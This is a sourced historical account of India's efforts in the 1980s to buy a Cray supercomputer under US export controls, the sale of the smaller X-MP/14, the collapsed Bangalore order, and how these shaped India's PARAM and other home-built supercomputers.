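# India's PARAM supercomputer and the American refusal to sell it the Cray it wanted

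## Why did India need American permission to buy a supercomputer?

India needed American permission to buy a supercomputer from the United States because the American government licensed every such export. Japan, the only other country that made these machines, had agreed in 1984 to attach matching conditions to its own sales. In the mid-1980s India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from Cray Research of Minnesota. After long talks, the United States agreed to sell only the one-processor X-MP/14, with conditions on its use. In 1991 the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), an Indian government body in Pune, delivered the PARAM 8000, the first of its PARAM line of supercomputers. The sale of a second Cray to India collapsed in 1992.

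### What counted as a supercomputer

The word "supercomputer" has never stood for a fixed speed. *Supercomputers* (1986), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, defines the term as the most powerful class of computers at any particular time, so a machine can drop out of the class when more powerful ones appear. Scientists rate these machines by how many floating-point operations they can do per second. These are additions, multiplications and similar operations on numbers with a decimal point. A million per second is one megaflops (Mflops) and a billion per second is one gigaflops (Gflops). The Cray-1, which made Cray's name in the 1970s, could in theory reach 160 Mflops.

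Much of that speed came from the way a Cray handled long rows of numbers. Suppose one addition takes six ticks of the processor's clock, because the hardware has to line up the decimal points, add the digits and tidy the result. An ordinary processor that finishes each addition before starting the next needs 384 ticks to add two rows of 64 numbers. A vector processor, the kind in the Cray, takes one instruction for the whole row and works like an assembly line. At every tick, a new pair of numbers enters and the earlier pairs move one stage along. The first sum comes out after six ticks and the other 63 follow at one per tick, for a total of 69 ticks. The advantage shrinks when a program doesn't work on long rows, for instance when each step needs the answer from the step before.

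A parallel computer instead gets its speed by dividing one problem among many processors, called nodes, that work at once. The X-MP/24 used both approaches, with two vector processors. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most computer scientists had concluded by 1986 that designs that took instructions one at a time could not keep improving at the old rate, and they hoped that mass-produced parts would make parallel machines cheaper for a given job. The Office also warned that computer scientists and mathematicians were only beginning to understand how to use parallel designs well. Part of the difficulty is that steps that must run in sequence limit the benefit of adding nodes. If a twentieth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of extra nodes can make the whole program more than twenty times faster.

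A computer's peak performance is what the hardware could do if every part were busy on every clock cycle, and its sustained performance is what it achieves on a real program. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, by L. M. Patnaik of the Indian Institute of Science, puts the peak of a single PARAM 8000 node at 4.25 Mflops, so 256 nodes have a peak of 1,088 Mflops, or about 1 Gflops. In actual applications the machine sustained between 100 and 200 Mflops. A buyer with a forecast to run cares about sustained performance, but the export rules used peak performance.

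### The monsoon and the computers India had

India said it wanted a Cray for weather forecasting. A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid of points. From the wind, pressure, temperature and moisture at each point and its neighbours, the computer calculates what each value will be a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it has covered the forecast period. A finer grid gives more detail but requires much more computation. Halving the distance between points in both horizontal directions quadruples the number of points and roughly halves the time step, so the computer has about eight times as much work to do. Vector processors suit this work very well because it applies the same arithmetic to thousands of points in turn.

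According to Firstpost, India began to recognise in the 1970s that it needed its own numerical forecasting, and an expert panel called for a centre for medium-range forecasts, mainly to serve farmers. These forecasts look roughly three to ten days ahead, which is long enough to help a farmer decide whether to sow or wait. The government formally set up the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in 1988. The centre says a supercomputer was the most important requirement for its core work, running a model of the global atmosphere.

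The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. Since 150 hours is over six days, the slower machines would finish the forecast after more than half of the period it covered had passed. The forecast's accuracy would still depend on the model and the observations fed into it, and a faster processor could not make up for a poor model or too few observations.

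The drought of 1987 showed how much India depended on the monsoon. ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure* records that rainfall that season fell 19 per cent short and that the drought affected about 300 million people. Over 70 per cent of India's cultivated land had no irrigation, and nearly two-thirds of the population lived by farming. Indian and American negotiators had already spent a year in deadlock over the Cray by the end of 1986, which makes it unlikely that the drought sent India looking for better forecasts, as ThePrint suggests. A ten-day forecast also could not have warned anyone in May that the July rains would fail. It could have told a farmer in June that the next week would be dry, which would have helped him decide when to plant rice.

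Patnaik lists the most powerful computers in India in 1987 and 1988, when the country was launching its own programme. The mainframes were the IBM 3090, the DEC 10 and 20, the CDC Cyber 730 and 830, the ICL 2100 and the NEC S1000. Below them came "superminis" from the Norwegian firm Norsk Data, and minicomputers such as the HP 1000, the PDP-11 and the MicroVAX. Most of these were foreign machines from well-known makers and were good enough to run a university or a ministry, but Patnaik puts the peak speed of all of them below 10 Mflops, less than a sixteenth of the peak of the Cray-1, which was no longer new.

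### Why Washington hesitated

A supercomputer that forecasts the weather can also be used to design weapons. In August 1985 William Schneider, an under secretary of state, listed the American concerns in a secret memorandum, now declassified among the papers in the US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985). They were nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's report added code-breaking. How much computing a nuclear bomb needs is contested, but the officials who granted licences in the mid-1980s took it for granted that supercomputers were useful for designing one.

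India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, which it described as peaceful. It refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, because it considered the treaty discriminatory against those states. The CIA's assessment *India* (February 1986) said the agency did not believe New Delhi had approved a large weapons programme and had seen none of the signs it would expect from one. But the agency also thought that India could have a device ready to test on short notice, and that evidence of a Pakistani bomb was weakening its restraint. The Americans therefore worried more about India's option to build weapons, which it openly kept, than about anything it was known to be doing. Pakistan was also the main American ally in South Asia and a likely target of any weapon India might design.

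Some officials in Washington also feared that a Cray in India would end up serving Soviet engineers. India had signed a treaty of friendship with Moscow in 1971, and the CIA's *India-USSR* (1986) estimated that it had bought $15 billion worth of Soviet arms over 25 years, the large majority of it since 1980. Even if nobody stole the Cray, a visiting scientist could run a program on it. The Christian Science Monitor also explained that software written on the supercomputer to speed up slower machines might reveal something of how the supercomputer worked.

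However, the same CIA analysts saw Indian policy moving towards the West. Rajiv Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1984, regarded Western countries as his natural partners in modernising the economy and thought the Soviet Union could not supply the technology India needed. The agency estimated that the Western share of India's military purchases had risen from about 20 to 45 per cent since the start of 1985. This shift gave the State Department a reason to favour the sale, to draw India closer, while opponents in the Pentagon could point to the arms India still bought from Moscow.

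### How the controls worked

The United States had controlled computer exports long before India's request. From 1949 it coordinated its restrictions with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. The Commerce Department issued American export licences under the Export Administration Act. India was not among the communist countries that CoCom proscribed, and it might have had an easier time if the controls had depended only on the buyer, but the export of a supercomputer was enough to trigger a review.

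India needed permission because the United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 to regulate their supercomputer exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, traces the agreement to the early 1980s, when Japanese firms began to compete seriously at the top of the market and American officials realised that controls on American machines alone would not work for long. For the first seven years, the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest computers, adding any new model that exceeded 100 Mflops. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the American side as a system of informal guidelines and negotiation between the manufacturers and an interagency group under the Commerce Department. The American controls applied to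 sales anywhere outside the United States, Japan and Canada.

None of this appeared in published regulations. According to Schneider's memorandum, even the arrangement's existence was classified. He reported that Japan had agreed to make every foreign sale conditional on a "no access" clause, which barred citizens of CoCom-proscribed countries from using the machine. The clause was a minor burden for most buyers, but for India it meant following American instructions, in its own building, to turn away scientists from a friendly power.

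The United States had not yet imposed this rule on itself. In the memorandum arguing that it should, Schneider admitted that visiting scientists from proscribed countries had received hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. When the agencies met on 12 August 1985, most accepted a ban for government machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office withheld their support because they thought the facts behind it were not well developed. The State Department counted 109 supercomputers of American origin worldwide, excluding those at the Defense Department, and 65 of them were in the United States.

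When Washington did not fully trust the buyer's country, a sale came with a safeguards plan, a set of conditions meant to prevent or expose any use that the licence did not allow. Goodman and colleagues give as examples round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged the computer's activity for review, and limits on who could go near the machine. According to the 1985 papers, American officials thought good practice in the United States meant locked premises for the computer and its terminals, passwords for every user, separate categories of access, and no links to networks with subscribers from proscribed countries. The National Science Foundation objected that even American sites had too many remote terminals to secure them all. Later, BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, had a standard plan in which the end user certified that it would not use the computer for a list of forbidden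 activities, and officials could add conditions where they saw more risk.

American manufacturers disliked the secrecy, which they considered made licensing arbitrary, and in 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. The department's first proposal, in December 1988, set the threshold at 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. Companies complained that this was too low. A revised proposal in January 1990 set three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, with safeguards that depended mainly on the destination country. Neither proposal became final. By late 1990 the agreement with Japan also needed rewriting, because computers were improving faster than officials could revise the list and several European firms not bound by the agreement seemed ready to enter the market.

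The new agreement of June 1991 set the threshold at 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Mtops are roughly comparable to Mflops, but the formula also counts operations on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles, so the two figures for one computer can differ. Both measure theoretical speed, so a parallel machine that sustained a tenth of its peak would look as powerful on a licence application as a vector machine with the same peak that sustained most of it.

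The rules on buyer countries mattered more to India. A White House statement (1991) required strict safeguards against misuse for any state that raised a security or proliferation concern, such as countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments would consult each other before every such export, and they might refuse some licence applications, depending on the buyer's country and the circumstances. Goodman and colleagues describe five levels of safeguards, from none between the United States and Japan to the full set for restricted countries such as Iran, whose applications officials would generally deny anyway. Washington began to raise the 195 Mtops threshold in 1994.

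### Why India could not simply turn to Japan

India showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer while its talks with Washington were stuck. Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi had all announced machines that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, appeared to be faster than the American ones. But a Japanese sale would also have fallen under the 1984 arrangement, and in November 1986 the American and Japanese governments agreed on ground rules for competing over the Indian order specifically.

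It is harder to judge how faithfully Japan kept these promises. Schneider told his colleagues in 1985 that the Japanese had been especially vigorous and had already refused three dozen visa applications under the agreement. Johnston reports that American manufacturers disagreed, saying that Japan enforced the guidelines loosely and that its firms sold in markets closed to their American rivals. Within weeks of the November 1986 agreement, Washington was also complaining that Japan was not complying. Schneider and the manufacturers both had something to gain, since he wanted American agencies to match Japan's strictness and they wanted easier rules. Enforcement may well have been loose enough for India to exploit. Still, a Japanese firm that sold to India without safeguards would have gone against its government's promise to the United States for a single order worth perhaps $15 or $20 million.

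Buying a supercomputer in secret was no more promising. Early supercomputers were large and rare, and they needed prolonged support from the manufacturer, so a smuggled one would have been hard to hide and even harder to keep running. By contrast, the Commerce Department freed the first wave of personal computers from export controls in January 1985, because factories around the world were making them by the million and no licensing office could track them.

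## What did the United States refuse, and what did it sell?

The United States refused to sell India the Cray X-MP/24 and sold it the smaller X-MP/14 for about $20 million. It then went two years without deciding whether to allow the sale of another Cray, which the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore (IISc) had ordered, and India gave up on that order in December 1992. Popular accounts often reduce this to one outright refusal by President Reagan. Reagan's correspondence with Rajiv Gandhi about the computer, Indian ministers' answers to questions in parliament, and news reports on the talks allow a more accurate account.

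### Two years of talks about who would control the machine

The supercomputer talks followed a wider agreement on technology. Reuters described this on 27 March 1987 as a memorandum that Gandhi and Reagan signed in 1985. But the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of super computers for Navy and I.A.F. by U.S.A* (1985), a page of ministers' answers from the upper house of India's parliament, says the two governments concluded the memorandum in November 1984 and settled the procedures for it in May 1985.

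The United States approved some military exports to India nearly two years before it cleared a Cray for Indian weather forecasters. According to the same answers, by December 1985 Washington had licensed a data system for an Indian frigate and agreed to export the General Electric F-404 engine for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that India was designing.

In March 1987 Reuters reported that India had been trying to buy an advanced supercomputer for more than two years. India preferred the two-processor Cray. The Christian Science Monitor reported that it wanted at least two machines and was also considering models from Control Data, another American maker. Some American officials were more willing to sell older technology. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, wasn't interested, and told the newspaper that if the Americans were throwing something "into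 the garbage pit", India was not going to pull it out.

The Soviet Union had also agreed to deliver supercomputers to India, a minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 18 December 1985. His statement appears in *Plantation in Andaman and Nicobar Islands* (1985), a page of parliamentary answers named after an unrelated question. Moscow had not mentioned any condition on how India used the machines. It was also supplying three large computer systems for India's oil and gas commission, and India could pay more than three-quarters of that bill in rupees, which saved scarce hard currency. On paper, these terms were much easier than anything Washington was offering. India kept negotiating for the Cray anyway, presumably because its officials did not think a Soviet machine would be as good.

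The talks with Washington stalled over who would control the computer in India. The Americans wanted their own people to operate it and the right to inspect it without warning. An American operator would see every program that users submitted and could reject any of them, and a surprise inspection would leave nobody time to alter the records. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that negotiators on both sides eventually conceded more than their instructions allowed, then sought their governments' approval.

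Negotiators reached a tentative agreement in New Delhi in early December 1986. Its details were secret, but The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped their demands for operators and surprise inspections. Washington still had to approve that concession. The State Department favoured the sale, but Indian officials expected the Pentagon to resist it. They also worried that the scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, which had thrown the Reagan administration into disarray, would delay a decision. A proposal to sell airborne radar aircraft to Pakistan was also straining relations. In India, Gandhi's critics doubted that the country needed the machine and disliked his plan to modernise with imported Western technology.

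### Reagan says yes, to a smaller computer

Reagan accepted the safeguards in March 1987. He wrote to Gandhi that his government had reviewed the agreements initialled in New Delhi and found them "a satisfactory base for the export of a supercomputer to India" (National Security Archive, 1987). The American ambassador, John Gunther Dean, delivered the letter by hand on 25 March. Gandhi later referred to it as a letter of 13 March, so Reagan probably signed it that day and Dean, who had been in Washington, carried it back.

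In the letter, Reagan offered Gandhi several favours besides the computer. He said that an American company would launch an Indian satellite early, and that the Defense Department had finished reviewing which technologies it could release for the Light Combat Aircraft. He also discussed nuclear proliferation at some length and urged Gandhi to consider the Pakistani president's proposals for mutual action. But the only condition he attached to the computer sale was the safeguards agreement, which India had already initialled.

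Reagan did not name a model. Two days after Dean delivered the letter, The New York Times reported that the United States was offering something weaker than India had requested. An Indian official told Reuters that if this was so, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". He confirmed that India had an offer but would not say how powerful the computer was. The American embassy called it "powerful" and "relevant to its needs", but would not say whether it was less than India had asked for. In one dispatch, Reuters described the gap first as a matter of generations and then as "somewhat less powerful", and the second description turned out to be accurate.

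The Indian official promised an announcement within two weeks, but it took more than six months. In May Chandresh Thakur, a member of the upper house, complained about the "procrastinated process" over American supercomputers and asked whether technology was reaching India in time to be of use. In his reply, K. R. Narayanan, the minister of state for science and technology, defended the government's general policy on foreign technology but did not mention the supercomputer, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Signing of technology transfer agreements by India* (1987).

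On 9 October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington, Dean and the Indian foreign secretary signed two agreements, one for the sale of an X-MP/14 and another setting guidelines for future American computer exports to India. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and reported that this model had previously gone only to Washington's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. Officials said the deal ended an embarrassing stalemate, and credited it to India's acceptance of the lesser machine. The approaching visit must have helped, since neither leader would have wanted to explain at the White House why the sale was still unsettled.

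### What India lost with the second processor

On 12 November 1987, K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the United States had agreed to release the X-MP/14 or equivalent models, but that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable" (*Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). A member had asked whether American reluctance had forced India to take the X-MP/14, and why the government was accepting an inferior computer. Singh said that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors, and that the X-MP/14 met India's needs.

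In Cray's model numbers, the first digit gives the number of processors and the second gives the memory in millions of 64-bit words. The X-MP/14 that India received had one processor and four million words of memory, or 32 megabytes, according to NCMRWF. The X-MP/24 had the same memory but two processors, so India got half the peak speed it had asked for. The effect on forecasting depended on the software. Programmers who divided a forecast between two processors could finish it in little more than half the time. Otherwise, one forecast would take about as long on either model, and the X-MP/24's second processor would be free for other work.

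Because the processors were identical, a Soviet engineer could have learned nearly as much about how a Cray worked from one as from two, missing only the parts that let the two cooperate. Refusing the X-MP/24 therefore did little to protect the technology, but it did limit how much computing power India would have, which mattered if the worry was weapons design. The choice may also have been a compromise within the American government, in which the State Department got its sale and the Pentagon kept the machine small. The officials involved gave no public explanation beyond security.

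Gandhi was less satisfied with the X-MP/14 than his minister, Singh, was. In October he replied to Reagan that India was going ahead with the purchase, and that he hoped the computer would "be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987), which implies that it did not yet meet them. A month later Singh told parliament that it did. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since Gandhi wanted a better machine and Singh was answering a hostile question. But India had spent more than two years asking for the larger model, so Gandhi's version is easier to believe.

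Rajiv Gandhi got a promise of more talks. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India*, announced on 20 October that the two governments would consult regularly so that supercomputer exports to India would keep up with scientific advances while protecting American technology. Reagan gave no date for an upgrade and did not mention the X-MP/24.

### Delivery, and the conditions in Delhi

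According to the Rajya Sabha (1988), the Department of Science and Technology signed a contract with Cray Research for the computer on 5 May 1988, together with an agreement for software and maintenance. NCMRWF, the forecasting centre that was to run the Cray, says it was dedicated to the nation on 25 March 1989. That was more than four years after India began trying to buy one, and about a third of the wait came after Washington had agreed to the sale. NCMRWF was established only in 1988, so a Cray delivered in 1986 would have arrived before the centre existed.

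The price is less certain than the dates. In December 1986, before the two sides had settled on a model, the Christian Science Monitor wrote of a $15 million computer. The later figure for the smaller machine was $20 million. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*, a 1994 article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, put the cost of the Cray at 200 million rupees, or roughly $14 million at the 1988 exchange rate. The reports may have counted different things, since software, disks and maintenance all cost extra. *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) reported that NCMRWF was paying Cray 25 million rupees a year for maintenance under the original agreement between the two countries. At that rate, eight years of maintenance would cost 200 million rupees, the magazine's figure for the machine itself.

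Most of what is known about the safeguards comes from Indians who disliked them. Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a set of slides for Indian industrialists, lists two features of the sale: a condition that India use the Cray only for non-nuclear work, and on-site surveillance by American officials to check that it did. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, wrote that the machine was under direct American security until 1994. These accounts can be reconciled with the reports of December 1986 that Washington had given up on American operators and surprise inspections. American officials could watch the computer without operating it, and if they were always in the building, they had no need for surprise visits. India may have kept the right to run the machine and accepted that Americans would look on.

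The rules had some effect, whoever enforced them. In May 1992 The Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers working on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had gone to the forecasters' Cray for "urgent calculations" and been turned away. The Indian press called this "American highhandedness", while Cray executives cited it as proof that the safeguards worked. The incident is decent evidence that the guards stopped people who asked openly, but it can't show whether anyone ran weapons calculations without their knowledge, for example by presenting a program as weather research.

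By then, the American position on the aircraft was strange. Reagan's letter approving the Cray had also offered technology for the fighter, and American engines were to power it, but its designers still could not use an American computer that was already in Delhi. One explanation is that calculating airflow over a wing is very similar to calculating it over a missile, so the guards could not easily allow one and forbid the other.

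NCMRWF may eventually have received Gandhi's upgrade. Ahmed called its computer an XMP-216, which in Cray's numbering means two processors and sixteen million words of memory. If he had the model right, the centre got the second processor that Washington had refused in 1987, along with four times the memory, sometime before 1997. NCMRWF mentions "significant augmentations" after 1989 but does not list this one, so Ahmed may have made a mistake.

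### The Cray that never left Wisconsin

Meanwhile IISc had ordered a Cray of its own. The main account of what happened to it is Stuart Auerbach's report in The Washington Post of 19 March 1993, which a Cray history site reprints as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. Cray Research built the $10 million computer, serial number 1205, around 1990, before the company had permission to export it. American officials argued for two years over how to make sure that nobody would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and in December 1992 India got tired of waiting and pulled out of the deal. When Auerbach wrote, the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels off, and technicians were using it to test replacement parts.

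The agencies' positions had changed since 1987. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control and campaigned against such exports, wrote in The Washington Post (1990) that the Commerce and State departments were pushing for supercomputer sales to India, Israel and Brazil, under heavy lobbying from IBM and Cray. The Pentagon had vetoed all these sales under Reagan, he wrote, but now favoured them. Only the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised the government on arms treaties, still opposed them, with help from the Energy Department.

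This makes sense given what each agency feared. Much of the opposition to the weather Cray had come from the fear that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, and by 1990 that fear was fading. The arms control agency worried about new nuclear powers, and the Energy Department, whose laboratories designed American nuclear weapons, knew how a supercomputer could help with that work. The end of the Cold War did not reassure either agency about India, which had still not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had launched its first intermediate-range missile in 1989.

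IISc was also a harder case than a weather centre. Milhollin pointed out that researchers there studied supersonic combustion and the stresses on rocket bodies, and that one project modelled the performance of solid rocket fuel on a computer. India's new missile used a solid-fuel first stage from its civilian space programme, so he expected such research to end up in missiles. He also doubted that inspectors could help. He argued that a Brazilian aircraft maker on the list of buyers could legitimately compute the flow of air around a fuselage, and that the computations for a missile were basically the same. That objection applies equally to an institute with an aeronautics programme. An unfamiliar job would stand out among the Delhi forecasters' work because they ran much the same program every day, but an institute's computer might run a hundred unrelated programs in a week.

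The Reagan administration had approved the X-MP/14 for India, and the computer had been in Delhi for a year when Milhollin's article appeared. Yet he wrote that the administration had kept supercomputers away from countries that were trying to get the bomb, and that the United States and Japan had agreed in 1984 not to sell them to developing countries that rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either the rule allowed exceptions or Milhollin made it sound firmer than it was. He was right that the Bangalore case would set a precedent. Cray and IBM had customers waiting in Brazil and Israel, and officials who licensed the Bangalore machine would have found it hard to refuse those customers.

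Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, relayed a trade newsletter's report that Washington wanted to station Cray representatives at IISc to make sure nobody used the computer for weapons, and that the Indian government balked. A similar demand for American operators had held up the weather Cray in 1986. By 1992 Indian officials also knew from the engineers' experience in Delhi that foreigners could keep Indian scientists off India's own supercomputer. Washington's 1991 agreement with Japan had also tightened the rules.

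The American government never formally turned IISc down. According to Auerbach, the Bush administration did not resolve the argument, and arms control officials stalled the licence. Three departments wanted to sell and two agencies did not, but the two prevailed because delay was enough to stop the sale. By early 1993 the X-MP design was about eleven years old, and Cray could not find another customer for No. 1205 because $10 million would then buy one of the company's newer machines. India would have had to accept foreign monitors in return for an outdated computer. Auerbach's sources disagreed about whether the outcome was a victory against the spread of nuclear weapons or a needless loss for American business.

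The institute was not denied an American supercomputer for long. In 1994, IBM installed one there that could do 1.4 billion operations per second, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*.

### How the story became a flat refusal

Reagan approved the sale of a Cray to India in March 1987, and it was in Delhi two years later, though it was not the model Gandhi wanted. The popular version of the story omits this sale. *PARAM*, a personal blog post (madhuchiddana3, 2015), says that Reagan "politely" rejected Gandhi's plea and that India then tried repeatedly to persuade him, without success. The claim that Indian officials then suggested buying from Moscow has some support, since the Soviet Union did make an offer in 1985.

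The mistake is fairly easy to understand. The March 1993 newsletter item was headlined "Unable to Buy a Cray", although its text made clear that India had by then owned one for four years. Martin and Raghuram began their 1996 article by calling the Cray a computer that America had denied to India seven years earlier, then described the X-MP that America had sold. Seven years earlier was 1989, the year the X-MP reached Delhi. They may have been thinking of the Bangalore order, if it was among the sales that the Pentagon vetoed under Reagan. A reader who remembered only their opening sentence would think that America had refused to sell India a Cray.

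The same confusion explains why Reagan appears in the story. The sale of No. 1205 collapsed under George H. W. Bush, a month before he left the White House. Gandhi had lost office in 1989 and was assassinated in May 1991, a year and a half before India withdrew the order. A story in which Reagan sends Gandhi home with nothing therefore combines the leaders from the talks about the weather Cray with the outcome of the talks about No. 1205.

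Other retellings get the dates wrong. *1987*, in the Indian trade magazine Dataquest, dates both the deal and the Cray's arrival in India to December 1987. But the agreements date from October 1987, the contract from May 1988 and the dedication from March 1989.

ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, an article about the meteorologist Jagdish Shukla, dates Gandhi's request to 1987, at least two years too late. Its account of the outcome, that Reagan gave India a "puny version" of what it had asked for, is about right. The article also includes the complaint that the Americans sold India "a very ordinary computer" at full price. The complaint about the price is plausible, since the reported price rose while the machine got smaller. But "very ordinary" is an unfair description of the X-MP/14, which had the same processor as the model Washington withheld and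 was far faster than the computers India already had.

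## Did the refusal cause India to build its own machines?

The American refusal helped cause India's supercomputer programme, but Indian engineers already had a parallel computer running in December 1986, and the government had supported Indian-made computers since 1971. The trouble over the Cray probably had more effect on how much the government would spend and how soon it wanted a result than on whether India would build its own machines. Weapons designers would have needed an Indian machine in any case, because American safeguards barred them from using any Cray India bought.

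### How C-DAC began

According to Patnaik, India decided in 1987 to build a supercomputer in the gigaflops range by a fixed deadline, mainly because of the delay in getting an X-MP for weather forecasting and a "firm belief" that Indians could develop the technology themselves. Patnaik worked at IISc rather than in the government, and his chapter appeared about eight years after the events, in a volume by Szymanski, Patnaik and Song (1996). His account is therefore a well-placed colleague's explanation rather than a record of the decision. He is careful, though, to write of delays in getting the Cray rather than a refusal.

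Vijay Bhatkar, the engineer who directed C-DAC, set out its three tasks in the abstract of a paper written while the work was still under way (Bhatkar, 1990, *Parallel computing*): to design internationally competitive parallel computers and bring them into commercial production, to demonstrate them on problems in science and engineering, and to encourage advanced research. The abstract does not mention the Cray, but the omission proves little because Bhatkar was writing for a conference in Europe, where a complaint about American export licences would have been out of place.

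Histories of C-DAC date its founding to November 1987, March 1988 or August 1988. By 19 November 1987, members of parliament were asking about an advanced computer centre planned for Pune. On 25 February 1988, the science minister, K. R. Narayanan, told the Rajya Sabha that the project office there was already open and that the government would "shortly" launch the centre as an autonomous institution. He called it the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing Technology, or C-DACT (*Development of advanced computer system*, 1988). The launch and the shorter name followed in March, and C-DAC celebrates its foundation day on 17 March. Its first three-year mission formally began in August 1988, which is why Bhatkar and Patnaik use that date.

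The mission aimed to build a parallel computer of 1,000 Mflops by 1991. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a set of slides by a C-DAC engineer, specifies that this meant peak performance. That was still a hundred times the peak of any computer Patnaik lists in India at the time. He says C-DAC started with a small core team and very little knowledge of the field. It brought in more than 20 universities, laboratories and companies to develop applications, and trained over 200 scientists to use the machine.

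C-DAC kept to its schedule. It had a 64-node prototype by August 1990, and on 17 August it held a meeting to offer the technology to Indian manufacturers, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Indigenous Super-Computer* (1990). It delivered the full 256-node PARAM 8000 in August 1991, three years to the month after the mission began.

### What the programme cost

Narayanan told parliament that the centre would cost 370 million rupees over three years. Patnaik gives the budget as 375 million, which is probably the same sum before rounding. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reported that C-DAC had invested 370 million rupees in PARAM. This figure supports Patnaik's statement that the project stayed within budget, unless it is just the original estimate repeated.

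Later accounts often put PARAM's cost at 300 million rupees and say a Cray cost the same. They may have confused two numbers. Down To Earth gave 370 million rupees for PARAM and immediately afterwards put the price of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million. The minister's figure is more reliable, since he gave it before the work started and had to answer for it in parliament.

Patnaik converts his 375 million rupees to about $12 million, which implies 31 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate in the mid-1990s, when he was writing. In 1988 a dollar cost about 14 rupees, so the budget was worth about $27 million. The mistaken figure of 300 million rupees would have been about $22 million. C-DAC had to import its processors, and the rupee fell throughout the three years, so the budget bought less abroad.

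The conversion matters because a budget of $12 million makes PARAM look cheaper than the X-MP/14, which reportedly cost $14 million to $20 million. At the 1988 rate, India budgeted more for PARAM than it paid for the X-MP/14. The money also built up C-DAC, which by the end of 1992 had about 200 scientists and engineers and centres in Bangalore and Delhi as well as Pune.

### The laboratories that could not use a Cray

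PACE, the Processor for Aerodynamic Computations and Evaluation, is the clearest case of Indians building a supercomputer because they could not get a Cray. Venkataraman, the physicist who started the project, recalled in *Parallel Computers* (1996) that he visited V. S. Arunachalam, the scientific adviser to the defence minister, while passing through Delhi in March 1987. Arunachalam told him that the Light Combat Aircraft programme needed a supercomputer and that "the CRAY is not available to us". He said the only alternative was to build one, and invited Venkataraman to leave the atomic energy department to do it.

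Reagan wrote to approve the sale of a supercomputer in the same month. Arunachalam may not have heard, but the news would have made little difference to him. The safeguards later barred this aircraft programme's engineers from using the weather Cray, and an X-MP/24 would almost certainly have come with the same restriction. So Arunachalam would have had the same reason to start PACE even if Washington had sold India the larger model immediately.

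Back at his laboratory, Venkataraman discussed the idea with a colleague, K. Neelakantan. They concluded that India could build a parallel computer but not a machine like the Cray, whose technology Venkataraman called too forbidding to imitate. A Cray got its speed from custom-built circuits, while a parallel computer could use mass-produced microprocessors already on the market. By December 1987 both men had moved to Hyderabad to start a defence laboratory, the Advanced Numerical Research and Analysis Group (ANURAG). It was formally established in May 1988 with barely a dozen staff, and PACE received its funds around August.

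Nuclear scientists built ANUPAM at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Bombay. Martin and Raghuram wrote that BARC and ANURAG both developed their own supercomputers because the United States had blocked the Cray's use in nuclear and space research. Patnaik's account ties ANUPAM to the refusal less directly. BARC's scientists had only ageing Norsk Data computers, which took hours to solve moderate problems. They experimented with transputers, the British microprocessors that C-DAC was also using, and in 1991 and 1992 they talked to C-DAC about getting a high-performance machine. They estimated they needed 200 Mflops of sustained performance. Then, "in view of the vulnerability of this programme", they decided to build their own.

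Patnaik does not explain what the programme was vulnerable to, but he probably meant that a nuclear laboratory could not safely rely on computers that somebody else might withhold. BARC may also have had a simpler reason to build its own machine, since the PARAM 8000 would have met BARC's requirement only on the programs it ran best. BARC built ANUPAM in 1992, four years after C-DAC's launch, although Patnaik's introduction lists it with the projects that started at the same time as C-DAC.

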